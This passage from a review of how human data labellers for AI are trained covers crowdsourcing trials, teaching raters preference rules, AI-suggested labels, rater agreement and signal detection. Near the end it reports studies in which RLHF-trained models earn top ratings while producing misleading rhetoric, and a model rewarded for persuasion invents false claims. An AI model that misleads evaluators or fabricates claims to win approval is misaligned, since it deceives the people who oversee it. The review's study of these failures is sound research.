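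Some examiners ignore the expert score, and Edwards and others found that they were more likely to do so if the reasons for it were unconvincing. If Ana learns only that the mould answer deserves a 1 for safety, she may think the expert is fussy. Being told about the chlorine gives her a reason to change her mind and a way to check whether the expert is right.

The difficulty of the test items matters too. Of the untrained examiners, 94% already passed the good student, so training could hardly improve on that. Thampy and colleagues also found that the benefits were clearest for borderline performances. Raters have most to learn from borderline items, but experts are also most likely to disagree about them. A designer can have several experts score each item separately, then build the first lessons around hard items on which they agree. The mould question would probably qualify, since a novice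 can easily miss the danger but few experts would dispute it.

Stricter scoring is one of the more consistent effects of training in the medical studies. Whether it is an improvement depends on how strict the raters were before. The untrained students in Pulakos's experiment were too lenient, and training corrected this, but after a three-day course in Tanzania, raters often marked "excellent" performances down to "average". In preference labeling, a rater who becomes equally strict with both answers will mostly choose the same one as before. In output grading, if a project trains its raters halfway through a comparison of two models, the second model may score lower only because the raters have become stricter. Having them regrade some of the first model's answers after the training would reveal this.

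## Experiments with paid online annotators

Many people who label data for AI developers are freelancers who take short jobs on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Medical schools can ask examiners back for a second training session, and employers can require managers to attend one, but these freelancers can quit at any moment, so training only works if they stay for it.

### Worked examples for hard web searches

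Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested several ways of training workers to do web searches that have a definite answer but usually take several queries. A much easier question of this kind would be which river flows through Charles Darwin's birthplace, which requires finding the town, Shrewsbury, and then the river, the Severn. Workers also had to write down each step and any failed attempts.

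The researchers assigned 1,872 Mechanical Turk workers in rotation to five groups. One group got no training, and each of the others did two training tasks:

- **Extra practice:** workers solved two more searches.
- **Practice, then solution:** workers solved two searches, and after each one saw the correct answer and an expert's step-by-step solution.
- **Expert examples:** workers only read the two expert solutions, and had to wait 30 seconds before they could move on.
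- **Checking peers' work:** workers read two solutions by other workers and answered questions about their quality.

Everyone then got the same five test searches in random order.

| Training | Accuracy per search | Finished all tasks | Training cost per worker | Correct answers per 100 starters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% | $0 | 94 |
| Extra practice | 54% | 19% | $2.43 | 52 |
| Practice, then solution | 51% | 19% | $2.44 | 50 |
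| Expert examples | 61% | 39% | $0.20 | 118 |
| Checking peers' work | 55% | 29% | $1.00 | 81 |

The last column multiplies the share of workers who finished by their average number of correct answers out of five.

Workers who read expert examples were the most accurate, as the algebra experiments would suggest. Their advantage over workers with no training was statistically significant but small by the usual standards, and their advantage over workers who checked peers' work was not significant. They were also by far the cheapest to train, because the researchers paid $0.10 for reading an example and up to $1.50 for solving a search. These figures leave out the cost of an expert's time to write the examples, but a project pays that only once.

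It is less clear what the examples taught. Workers who read them spent 9.6 minutes on each test search, compared with 8.3 for untrained workers, and wrote longer accounts of what they did. When Doroudi and colleagues asked them to rate the training's effectiveness, they gave it 4.08 out of 5 for helping them understand the task but only 3.25 for improving their search ability. The examples may have worked partly by showing workers how much effort the job required. If so, they would help an inattentive rater like Ben as well as one like Ana, who still has to learn the rules.

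### How unequal dropout can mislead

The accuracy figures cover only workers who reached the test. About half of the untrained workers (53%) and half of those who read examples (52%) reached it, but only a quarter of those who had to solve extra searches first did.

Dropout like this can make useless training look effective. Suppose half the people who start a job would get 70% of the searches right, the other half would get 30% right, and the training teaches them nothing. If everyone takes the test, the average is 50%. If the training is tedious and the better searchers are twice as likely to stay, the average among those who take the test is 57%.

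The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because good searchers may have left for better-paid work. Workers' reasons for quitting included boredom, difficulty and poor pay for the time. So we can't tell whether extra practice raised accuracy from 48% to 54%. The comparison between expert examples and no training is more reliable, since nearly equal shares of both groups stayed, though people who quit while reading an example may differ from those who quit during a hard search.

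The last column of the table avoids the problem by counting everyone who started. By that measure, expert examples still did better than no training, while both kinds of practice produced only about half as many correct answers as no training. But the measure reflects what a project gets from each recruit, so it mixes learning with persistence. The results might differ for a project that pays properly for onboarding and then employs its raters for months.

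### Why practice followed by a solution did badly

The group that practiced and then saw an expert solution did worse than any other trained group, although one might expect this method to combine the benefits of practice and examples. The method resembles frame-of-reference training, in which people commit to a score before they see the expert's.

This group's results varied a lot between questions. On the easiest question, 84% of its answers were correct, more than in any other group. On another, 26% were correct, compared with 43% for workers without training. Doroudi and colleagues noticed that many wrong answers were answers to an intermediate step, such as Shrewsbury instead of the Severn, and that this group made that mistake least often. They suggest that workers who had made it in training saw their error in the expert solution, corrected it and read no further. The question with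 the 26% result had no common intermediate answer, so learning to avoid that mistake didn't help there.

Workers who got the training searches right may also have thought they were doing well enough and tried less hard. The answer to the question with the 26% result was the three-word name of a freeway, and Doroudi and colleagues suspect that some workers gave the first three-word freeway name they found.

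Ana could react in the same way. After choosing the wrong answer to the mould question, she might learn to look out for bleach and ignore how the expert compared the steps. Doroudi and colleagues propose asking workers how the expert's approach differed from their own, though they did not test this. In a frame-of-reference session, raters already make a similar comparison with the trainer and in discussion, which may be why that method works better than a solution on a web page.

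### Examples written by other workers

Some projects have no expert who can write examples, so Doroudi and colleagues looked for a way to use workers' solutions instead. Checking a peer's solution is a form of output grading, and it seems to have made people better at the searches. The experiment did not test whether practice at searching makes people better graders.

The researchers first asked what kind of peer solution was most useful. Of the features they examined, only a solution's length predicted how well workers did after checking it (correlation 0.46). Whether the solution had reached the right answer made no clear difference. A long account of a failed search may still show useful techniques, but it seems much riskier to give trainees a long argument for the wrong verdict on the mould question, because they could learn the verdict.

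In a second experiment, 954 new workers either read expert examples, checked randomly chosen peer solutions, or checked one short solution and then one of at least 800 characters. Their accuracy was 59%, 57% and 59%, respectively. The differences were not statistically significant, so selecting solutions by length had no demonstrable benefit.

Doroudi and colleagues then picked out the 34 workers who had checked a short solution of at least 500 characters and a long one of at least 1,000. These workers got 69% of their searches right, significantly more than those who checked randomly chosen solutions. The researchers conclude that checking peers' work can be even more effective than reading expert examples, but this is too strong a conclusion to draw from a group of 34 that they defined after running the experiment. Length is also a crude guide to how useful a solution is to check. The longest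 solution in the first experiment was long because it contained long web addresses, and the workers who checked it did worse than those who checked any other.

A follow-up, *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere* (Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill, 2019), tested a task closer to preference labeling, in which workers wrote reviews comparing two similar products. Seeing high-quality examples improved their reviews, at least on a similar task, but seeing one or two randomly chosen examples by other workers did not significantly improve them. Some high-quality examples taught better than others, so the best review isn't necessarily the best example. A project could collect the reasons its most accurate raters give, but someone should check them and choose which to keep in the course based on trainees' later accuracy.

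### Teaching people a rule for their preferences

The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) come closest to a trial of training for preference raters. They dealt with preferences, unlike the web searches, which had correct answers. A developer who learns from people's choices has to assume some rule that connects those choices with what people value. The researchers tried to get people to choose according to the assumed rule instead of looking for a rule that fits people better.

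Participants first learned a simple computer game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. In its basic form, each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants then saw pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and chose the path they preferred in each pair.

Suppose that on path A the van picks up a coin but drives away from the destination. It has scored −2 and can still earn at most 42 more points. On path B, the van collects nothing but drives toward the destination. It has scored −3 and can still earn at most 46 more. Someone following the "partial return" rule compares only the scores so far and chooses A, while someone following the "regret" rule compares the best possible final scores, 40 and 43, and chooses B.

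Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing people's choices, and tested the training a second time with a new game.

| Intervention | Shift towards score so far | Shift towards best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant numbers beside each path | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then choices in the same game | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then choices in a new game | Yes | No |
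| Rewording the question | Small | Not significant |

Showing participants the numbers worked, even without instructions to use them. About 40 people in each group provided usable data, more than in any of the other experiments. But a real developer doesn't have these numbers, and wouldn't need to ask for preferences if it did, so the result only shows that people can be influenced.

In the training, participants first learned to calculate the relevant score and practised on a few paths, with feedback. They then chose one path from each of six pairs without guidance, before learning the rule and going through a detailed example. They practised on six more pairs with feedback and explanations, learned which kinds of reasoning to avoid, and practised on another six. Finally, they made 50 choices without feedback. The training made the study about twice as long as it was for people who learned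 only the game.

Rewording the question took much less effort. Instead of asking "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked some people which path had "better immediate outcomes" and others which one reflected "better decision-making". Only the first wording had a significant effect. In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the van to a random place, neither wording significantly shifted choices towards the intended rule, and one significantly shifted them towards a different rule. Even a small change of wording is therefore worth testing before it is used.

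### When training did not carry over

In one experiment, participants learned a rule with the delivery van and then had to apply it in a new game, judging the paths of a spaceship with different costs and rewards. People who had learned to compare the scores so far still did so in the new game. Those who had learned to compare the best possible final scores followed that rule no more closely than untrained people did.

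Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect cognitive overload, since estimating a best possible score is harder than adding up points, and participants also had to learn a second game. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), people with the harder rule rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for the others. People with the harder rule also rated their ability to work out the score lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. In the experiment with only one game, the two groups did not differ significantly on these questions.

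This fits cognitive load theory, but 2.4 is close to "very easy", and a question about focus does not measure load directly. Another possible explanation is that training had less room to improve people's choices, because the untrained group's choices already fitted the harder rule fairly well. The two explanations could both be partly right. The researchers suggest teaching people to estimate the best final score by intuition instead of calculating it. A course for raters could also let them practise a rule until it is easy before moving to an unfamiliar subject.

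Each experiment with training had only ten people per group. In their statistical tests, the researchers treated the about 500 choices per group as independent observations, although each person made 50 of them, so the tests make the results look more certain than they are.

They also excluded people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, and recruited replacements. In the experiment with one game, they excluded 9 of the 19 untrained people and 9 of the 19 who learned to compare the scores so far, but only 1 of the 11 who learned the harder rule. As with dropout, excluding many more people from one group than another can make groups that started out alike different.

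Trained and untrained participants also answered different questions. The researchers asked trained participants which path had the higher score of the kind they had just learned to calculate, and asked untrained participants which path they preferred. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training from that of the question.

### Better judgement or conformity?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they wanted to change how people express their preferences, not what they value. Participants' opinions of the rules confirm that what people express and what they value can differ. In the experiment with one game, people who had learned to compare the best possible final scores rated their agreement with that rule 6.3 out of 7 on average. Those who had learned to compare scores so far rated their agreement with their rule only 4.2, but their choices still moved towards it.

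Getting people to follow a rule can still be useful. If the developer's formula assumes that people compare best possible final scores, the model should learn more accurately from people who do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by learning a scoring system from people's choices and checking how well a van that followed it would drive. Training people in this harder rule led to good driving more often. But training them to compare scores so far led to worse driving than no training in the same game, even though they followed their rule closely.

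The researchers attribute this result to a weakness in the formula. When two paths both have three moves, adding one point to the value of every move raises both totals by three and changes nobody's choice. It is therefore impossible to tell from these choices whether driving around loses points or earns them, and a van that earns points by driving around has little incentive to reach its destination. The researchers had included some pairs of unequal length to deal with this, but apparently not enough. The training would have looked successful if they had measured only how well the raters followed the rule.

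Whether conformity is a fault depends on what the developer wants from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' own judgement and raters who provide independent evidence. In the first role, Ana should apply the rule that a major safety fault outweighs everything else, even if she would have weighed things differently. In the second, training her to agree with the designers removes the independent evidence they are paying for. The early Anthropic project that did not select workers by agreement took the second approach, and its researchers wrote that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

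The mould question can test more than whether raters follow the guideline, because mixing vinegar and bleach releases chlorine regardless of the guideline. If training makes Ana better at finding dangers in answers unlike those she practised on, and an independent chemist confirms those dangers, she has learned something about judging. No such check exists when the choice is between two tones of voice, so it would be more honest to describe training on those items as teaching the developer's house style.

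### Goals, rules and pay

None of this training helps much if people don't try. Rechkemmer and Yin tested whether having a goal would get workers to learn more in *Motivating Novice Crowd Workers through Goal Setting* (2020). They had 659 Mechanical Turk workers compare photographs of two meals and say which contained more fat, fibre, protein or carbohydrate. Each comparison was a choice between two options with a known answer, much like the leap-year question.

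Every worker took a 12-question test, followed lessons on nutrition and could then do up to ten practice tasks. Before the lessons, some were given one of three goals: to answer at least 10 of 12 questions correctly on the next test, to learn which foods are high in each nutrient, or to do at least nine practice tasks. Others set their own goal of one of these three kinds, and a control group had no goal. All took another test straight after the training, and most came back for further tests two days and a week later.

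The goals did not significantly affect how much workers learned or how accurate they were later. Among workers who said they were strongly motivated by learning, a learning goal led to more improvement than an assigned target score, but the benefit had disappeared two days later.

Workers with an assigned practice goal practised significantly more than everyone else but didn't learn significantly more. Across the whole experiment, people who did at least five practice tasks improved more than those who did fewer, but this is probably because people who choose to practise are keener or pay more attention. Among workers who completed all ten tasks, those with an assigned practice goal gained 1.01 questions on average, compared with 1.22 for workers with another kind of goal or none. Rechkemmer and Yin think many workers with the assigned goal did just enough to meet it.

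A project that makes 50 practice items compulsory may get the same result, so it should require raters to reach a certain accuracy rather than complete a set number of items. If raters who did optional practice turn out to be better, that doesn't show that practice works.

Rechkemmer and Yin paid everyone the same regardless of accuracy to isolate the effect of the goals, and they suggest that goals might work better with a reward attached. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tested instructions and pay together in an experiment with 307 annotators, who were given clear rules, incomplete rules or more general standards. About half also had an extra financial incentive. Clear rules and higher pay both increased performance. This is a reason to work on both instructions and pay when a project doesn't know whether its raters are more like Ana or Ben.

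### When people copy the examples

Workers can learn the wrong thing from examples that share an irrelevant feature. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers had written to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared a pattern of a few words, and about 60% of the questions the workers wrote had the same pattern. In one dataset about the duration of events, "how long" appeared in all the examples and in 88% of the workers' questions, although there are many other ways to ask about duration.

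The task itself might have called for these phrases, so Parmar and colleagues compared questions that workers had written with and without examples for two of the datasets. The patterns were much less common in the questions written without examples. Giving workers more examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. One dataset had 18 examples, 72% of which followed the same pattern, and workers used that pattern in at least 85% of their questions.

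The copying also affected the models. Using a set of questions about numbers, Parmar and colleagues trained a model only on those that followed the pattern. It scored 76 out of 100 on similar questions and 32 on the rest. They recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a large and varied pool of examples.

These workers were writing, so the result applies most directly to red-teamers, who may fixate on the attacks in their training examples. Raters write little but could pick up patterns in the verdicts. If the answer with a numbered list loses in every worked judgement, as it does in the mould question, Ana may learn to distrust numbered lists. A designer can prevent this by including cases in which the list wins, and can test for it with items where the safer answer has a numbered list.

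Feedback may also make annotators' work less varied. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) followed two groups at IBM for about a year as they wrote difficult conversations for testing chatbots. One group dealt directly with the researchers, and the other received instructions and feedback through an outside company. The first group produced better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. Feedback may not be the only cause, because the researchers did not assign people at random, and the first group was paid by the hour and the second by the task.

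### Suggested labels

An AI model can also suggest a label for the item a rater is judging. Unlike a worked example, the label gives the rater the answer to the current item without the reasoning they would need to judge the next one.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested AI suggestions with 410 annotators. In the main experiment, people read quotations from conversations about Covid vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Some had no suggestions. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as an unlabelled list, as a list labelled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. Five people judged each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

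Without suggestions, 40% of GPT-4's themes were also chosen by a majority of annotators. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Annotators took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quotation instead of 54, although some of the difference may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Annotators with suggestions also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple test questions about as often as the others, so they had not just stopped reading.

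The influence is a serious problem if the developer uses the labels to evaluate the same model. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although the model had not improved. The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the conversations. People applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw suggestions in a list.

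Schroeder and colleagues can't say which labels were more accurate, because the task is subjective and they had no expert reference labels. Perhaps some suggestions drew attention to themes that people had missed. Agreement between annotators can't show which labels were more accurate either, because they all saw the same suggestions. A project that wants independent judgements should have raters record their own label first and show them the suggestion afterwards, if at all.

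### Evidence from preference raters

No published trial seems to have compared worked examples with other training for preference raters, tested fading guidance with these raters, or compared how novice and experienced raters respond to guidance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested explanation, example, practice and feedback together, so their results can't show which part mattered. Doroudi and colleagues tested examples and practice separately, but for web searches.

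Some projects already use such methods without testing them. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, had all preference annotators complete a calibration phase first. It credits its recruitment and training with laying the foundation for high agreement, but had no untrained group for comparison. In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a project on judging the quality of explanations, seven annotators had to write their own explanation for every solved example in the guide before starting work. This closely resembles a self-explanation prompt, but the project also had no comparison group.

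The figures in *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) look more encouraging. Its annotators looked for careless arguments in reviews of scientific papers, such as dismissing a paper because its topic is too narrow. Their kappa was 0.32 in the first round, when they used existing guidelines, and 0.36 in the second, when they used more detailed ones. For the third round the researchers added an example of each type of argument, citing the research on worked examples, and kappa rose to 0.48. But everyone got the examples at the same time, after two rounds of practice, so the practice may have produced some or all of the improvement. The annotators could also have agreed more often just because they copied the same examples.

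## Observations of labelers at work

There are no trials of training for preference raters, so the closest evidence comes from studies that recorded how people label but did not vary their training. These studies can show what raters get wrong, but not whether different training would have prevented the errors.

### How often raters agree

How much raters agree depends heavily on what they have to decide. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests whether AI systems that act in the physical world, such as robots, recognise danger. Two experts independently marked 400 responses on narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response identified the source of the risk. Their kappas ranged from 0.97 to 1.00.

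Raters agree much less on broader judgements. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) had 468 crowd workers assess 900 AI assistant responses for behaviour such as asking a clarifying question instead of guessing what the user wants. Krippendorff's alpha between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.320, although the study included attention checks. Alpha between an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, and the workers' average was 0.583. Where the workers and o3 differed, Sturgeon and colleagues tended to side with o3 in the cases they reviewed, perhaps because the workers lacked time or knowledge of the subject. They don't treat the workers' scores as reference labels.

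Preference raters also often disagree. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked online workers to choose between paired responses from the same early Anthropic dataset. The workers' choices matched the dataset's labels 59% of the time in the first study and 56% in the second; chance would give 50%. The researchers who created the dataset had agreed with their own workers only 63% of the time. Each original label came from one worker, so a mismatch doesn't show who was wrong.

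Experts can disagree just as much. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI model. Given two proposals, different researchers preferred the same one only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Agreement with people outside the pair did not improve across all labels (it was 49%), but among labels given with strong confidence it rose from 59% to 68%. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%.

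AISI's agenda includes the question of whether raters should discuss items, and this result is some evidence that discussion helps if people also report how sure they are. However, the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons. The researchers could also change their confidence after talking, so the figures from before and after the discussion cover different pairs of proposals.

The benchmark has 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that experts match its labels 77% of the time. They kept only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident about after discussion. The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases, not to proposals in general.

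Agreement can also look high because reviewers know the outcome. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in long tasks, reviewers learned how each choice turned out before giving a second opinion on it. Of the 172 second opinions with a clear preference, 170 matched the label, but this doesn't measure how often people would have chosen correctly beforehand.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

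A course should reduce mistakes without erasing real differences of opinion, so it matters how much disagreement each one causes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an earlier study, *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which found that raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Raters often differed about how long an answer should be, how to organise it, or whether the model should have refused. A course that taught everyone to prefer short answers would raise agreement but hide real differences in what users want.

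Mistakes may have played a larger part among the safety researchers. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Another 11% came from confusing text or doubt about how far a proposal should answer its prompt. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and in 23% they had different expectations, for instance about whether a technique would work in new settings. The rest had other causes.

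Training could plausibly help with the misreading and the gaps in knowledge, which together make up about a quarter of the total. The different expectations are harder to classify. One researcher may well be right about a technique, but nobody can check yet, so a trainer has no good reason to teach either view.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators and found that models and people agreed much less on texts that people disagreed about. It attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions, but difficulty could produce the same pattern. The mould question, for example, has a right answer, but it might still split both raters and models because some would miss the chlorine. When two raters disagree, a project could show them steps 2 and 6 side by side. If they then agree, one of them had probably made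 a mistake.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises researchers to work out where a task lies between these extremes before deciding what to do about disagreement. The February question is at one end, and a choice between two tones of voice is close to the other.

Some raters may not have a firm opinion. Wu had 50 online workers choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice on a new page. Four times per person, Wu secretly replaced the chosen response with the rejected one and presented it as the worker's choice. The workers failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. In a well-known earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

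This complicates the advice to have someone read trainees' reasons. Justifications for swapped responses were as long as genuine ones and took as much time to write, so a fluent explanation doesn't show why someone made a choice. The result doesn't prove that the workers' original choices were arbitrary. The new page no longer showed both responses, and workers had no reason to expect a trick, so some may have forgotten the text or trusted the page. Ana's reasons would probably be more informative if she had to name the decisive fault before choosing, with both answers still on the screen. Wu recommends making raters state their criteria first, but did not test this.

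Developers may not notice later that labels were unstable. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels used to train a reward model, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But in the smaller of two models, swapping about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse responses.

### Learning on the job

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, followed 25 people as they learned to recognise social influence in AI-generated dialogues. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and fifteen were non-experts (teachers, parents and adolescents). The annotators looked for 20 techniques, such as flattery, and described the influencer's intentions, the target's reactions and the possible consequences.

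All the labellers first had a lesson on the definitions. They labelled 30 dialogues in a week, about 175 more over the next two weeks, and then the same 30 again. After the first round, they could ask questions in a group session, which left out example dialogues to avoid influencing particular judgements.

People felt they had improved. Self-rated competence rose by 0.57 standard deviations and self-confidence by 0.39, and all groups reported more certainty about their labels. They also worked faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue in the last round, down from 6.6 in the first. Measures of their work changed much less consistently.

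| Measure | Experts, first round | Experts, last round | Non-experts, first round | Non-experts, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on techniques (alpha) | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Intentions listed per dialogue | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| Reactions listed per dialogue | 1.40 | 1.83 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Consequences listed per dialogue | 2.28 | 3.27 | 2.45 | 2.51 |

Non-experts became more certain but agreed with each other no more than before. Experts agreed slightly more and listed significantly more intentions, reactions and consequences. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but the researchers also found that later descriptions tended to be broader and more detailed in all groups, especially among experts. Perhaps the experts could connect each dialogue to things they already knew, as cognitive load theory would suggest.

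The researchers had no reference labels, so they tested label quality indirectly. They gave an AI model 30 labelled dialogues from either the first or the last round and measured how well it reproduced labels from the middle round. The model scored 0.521 with the first-round labels and 0.536 with the last-round labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the same 25 people produced the middle-round labels and may have settled into shared habits by then, so the last-round labels could fit those habits better without being more accurate.

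The study also had no control group, and everyone saw the same 30 dialogues twice, so some of the extra speed and detail may come from remembering them.

Even the self-reports are hard to interpret. The overall workload score on the NASA-TLX rose by about a fifth, although learners were working faster. The score for their own performance fell, which Markiewicz and colleagues take as a sign that learners had become more aware of their mistakes. On the standard form of the questionnaire, however, a lower performance score means people think they did better.

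### Direct and indirect feedback

The year-long IBM comparison gives some idea of what feedback adds to practice. Seven annotators had direct contact with the researchers, and 40 worked through the outside company. Both groups wrote conversations and corrected the AI system's answers. In a pilot, the two groups produced similar work, with about four exchanges and one or two corrected answers per conversation. After the researchers asked both groups for harder conversations, the direct group averaged 7.6 exchanges and 7.0 corrections, compared with 4.2 and 3.0 for the other group.

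In the final review, 87% of the direct group's conversations passed, compared with 69% of the other group's. The real gap may have been larger, because the outside company had already rejected 309 of its 800 conversations. But the direct group did the reviewing, and Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that its members may have preferred their own work.

The gap opened only after the pilot, so the direct group probably did not just write more demanding conversations from the start. But its members also had more experience and were paid by the hour, and both differences could matter more once a task becomes harder. Someone paid per accepted conversation has less reason to spend an extra half hour on one.

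Practice alone did not correct every misunderstanding. Of the 24 outside annotators who answered a survey, ten had written more than 100 conversations, and three of those ten still put the steps of the task in the wrong order. All seven in the direct group had the order right. Similarly, Ana could judge hundreds of answers about dates and only get faster at applying the divide-by-four rule.

The direct group also helped the researchers find faults in the guidelines. Its members raised many of the problems that appeared in the outside group's early work, so the researchers used their questions to improve the instructions for everyone. A project that can't talk to all its raters could still improve its guidelines by talking to a few.

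### What raters read before choosing

De Langis and colleagues recorded how 300 online workers read 1,000 pairs of responses, with three workers per pair. Workers first saw two examples and did two practice items. The text was blurred except where they held the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed what they read and for how long.

Workers re-read something in 54% of trials. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38%, the user's prompt in 26%, and the response they rejected in 25%. When they re-read anything, they usually finished with their chosen response, which suggests a last check before submitting. They skipped more words in rejected responses than in chosen ones, mostly near the end.

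These habits would be risky with the mould question. A rater who stops reading answer A at step 4 will miss the bleach, and one who has already rejected the rambling answer B may skip its warning.

De Langis and colleagues found that workers who agreed with each other re-read more. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The share of words that people read made no clear difference to agreement.

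A course could teach raters to read both answers to the end, look at the prompt again before choosing, and reread the rejected answer. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses. But the correlations don't show that any of this would help. Raters may agree more on easy items and have time for a quick last check, while going back and forth on hard ones. Conscientious raters may also reread more and judge better for separate reasons, in which case requiring others to scroll through an answer twice would not make them pay attention.

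The result for skipped words also doesn't show that skipping is safe, because two raters who both stop at step 4 will agree on answer A even if they both missed a later fault. A better test would randomly assign some raters to reread both answers, then compare the two groups' accuracy on items with a decisive fault near the end. It should use ordinary text, because uncovering blurred words may change how people read.

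### Persuasive wrong answers

Raters can also read every word and still believe something false. In Wu's experiment, a participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned Venus. The page then showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu cites an older finding that RLHF can teach language models to mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating, an increase of 48%. But in a test about a marketplace, the model produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

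*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model only for changing a listener's beliefs. When trained with a stubborn listener, the model went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. It used false information less often when trained with a neutral listener. The listeners were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how easily people are fooled, but it suggests that telling raters to be harder to convince could backfire if they can't check the claims.

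Checking individual claims seems more promising. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations in which people and AI models tried to persuade someone to accept an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Persuaders used misleading statements without outright false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, so a rater who suspects an argument is misleading can often look for a false claim in it. That would not be enough for the mould question, where no single step is wrong.

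Style is a less reliable clue. AI models arguing for correct answers used more mathematics and appealed more to general principles than those arguing for wrong ones. But if Ana learned to trust arguments that use mathematics, a model trained on her choices could learn to use mathematics when arguing for wrong answers.

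## Studies of fatigue, sustained attention and rare failures

A rater who catches a dangerous answer in the morning may miss a similar one in the afternoon. "Fatigue" could refer to any of three different problems here. Her work may get worse the longer she keeps at it. She may have seen hundreds of sound answers in a row and stopped expecting a fault, which can happen even if she is well rested. Or she may have spent the day reading about suicide and abuse and be too distressed to judge as she normally would.

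### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose Ana has to flag every answer that has a major fault. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions like this, separates her sensitivity from her threshold, or criterion. Sensitivity is how well she can tell faulty answers from sound ones, and the threshold is how much evidence of a fault she needs before she flags an answer.

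Sensitivity and the threshold are both calculated from the hit rate H, the share of faulty answers the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sound answers she flags. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher c means she is more reluctant to flag answers.

| Ana's state | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
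|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 1.2% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Lower threshold | 89% | 11% | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Lower sensitivity | 64% | 12% | 1.5 | 0.4 |

If Ana's threshold for flagging an answer rises, she misses twice as many faults as usual, although she can still tell faulty answers from sound ones as well as ever. If her sensitivity falls, she misses nearly as many faults and also flags more sound answers. These two states are hard to distinguish by counting only missed faults, but a lesson on household chemicals would be far more useful if her sensitivity had fallen.

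### When one answer in a hundred is faulty

Suppose Ana, in her usual state, checks 10,000 answers, of which 1% are faulty. She flags 80 of the 100 faulty answers and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 80 of her 575 flags, or about 14%, are right. If she judged the same way in a practice set where half the answers were faulty, 94% of her flags would be right.

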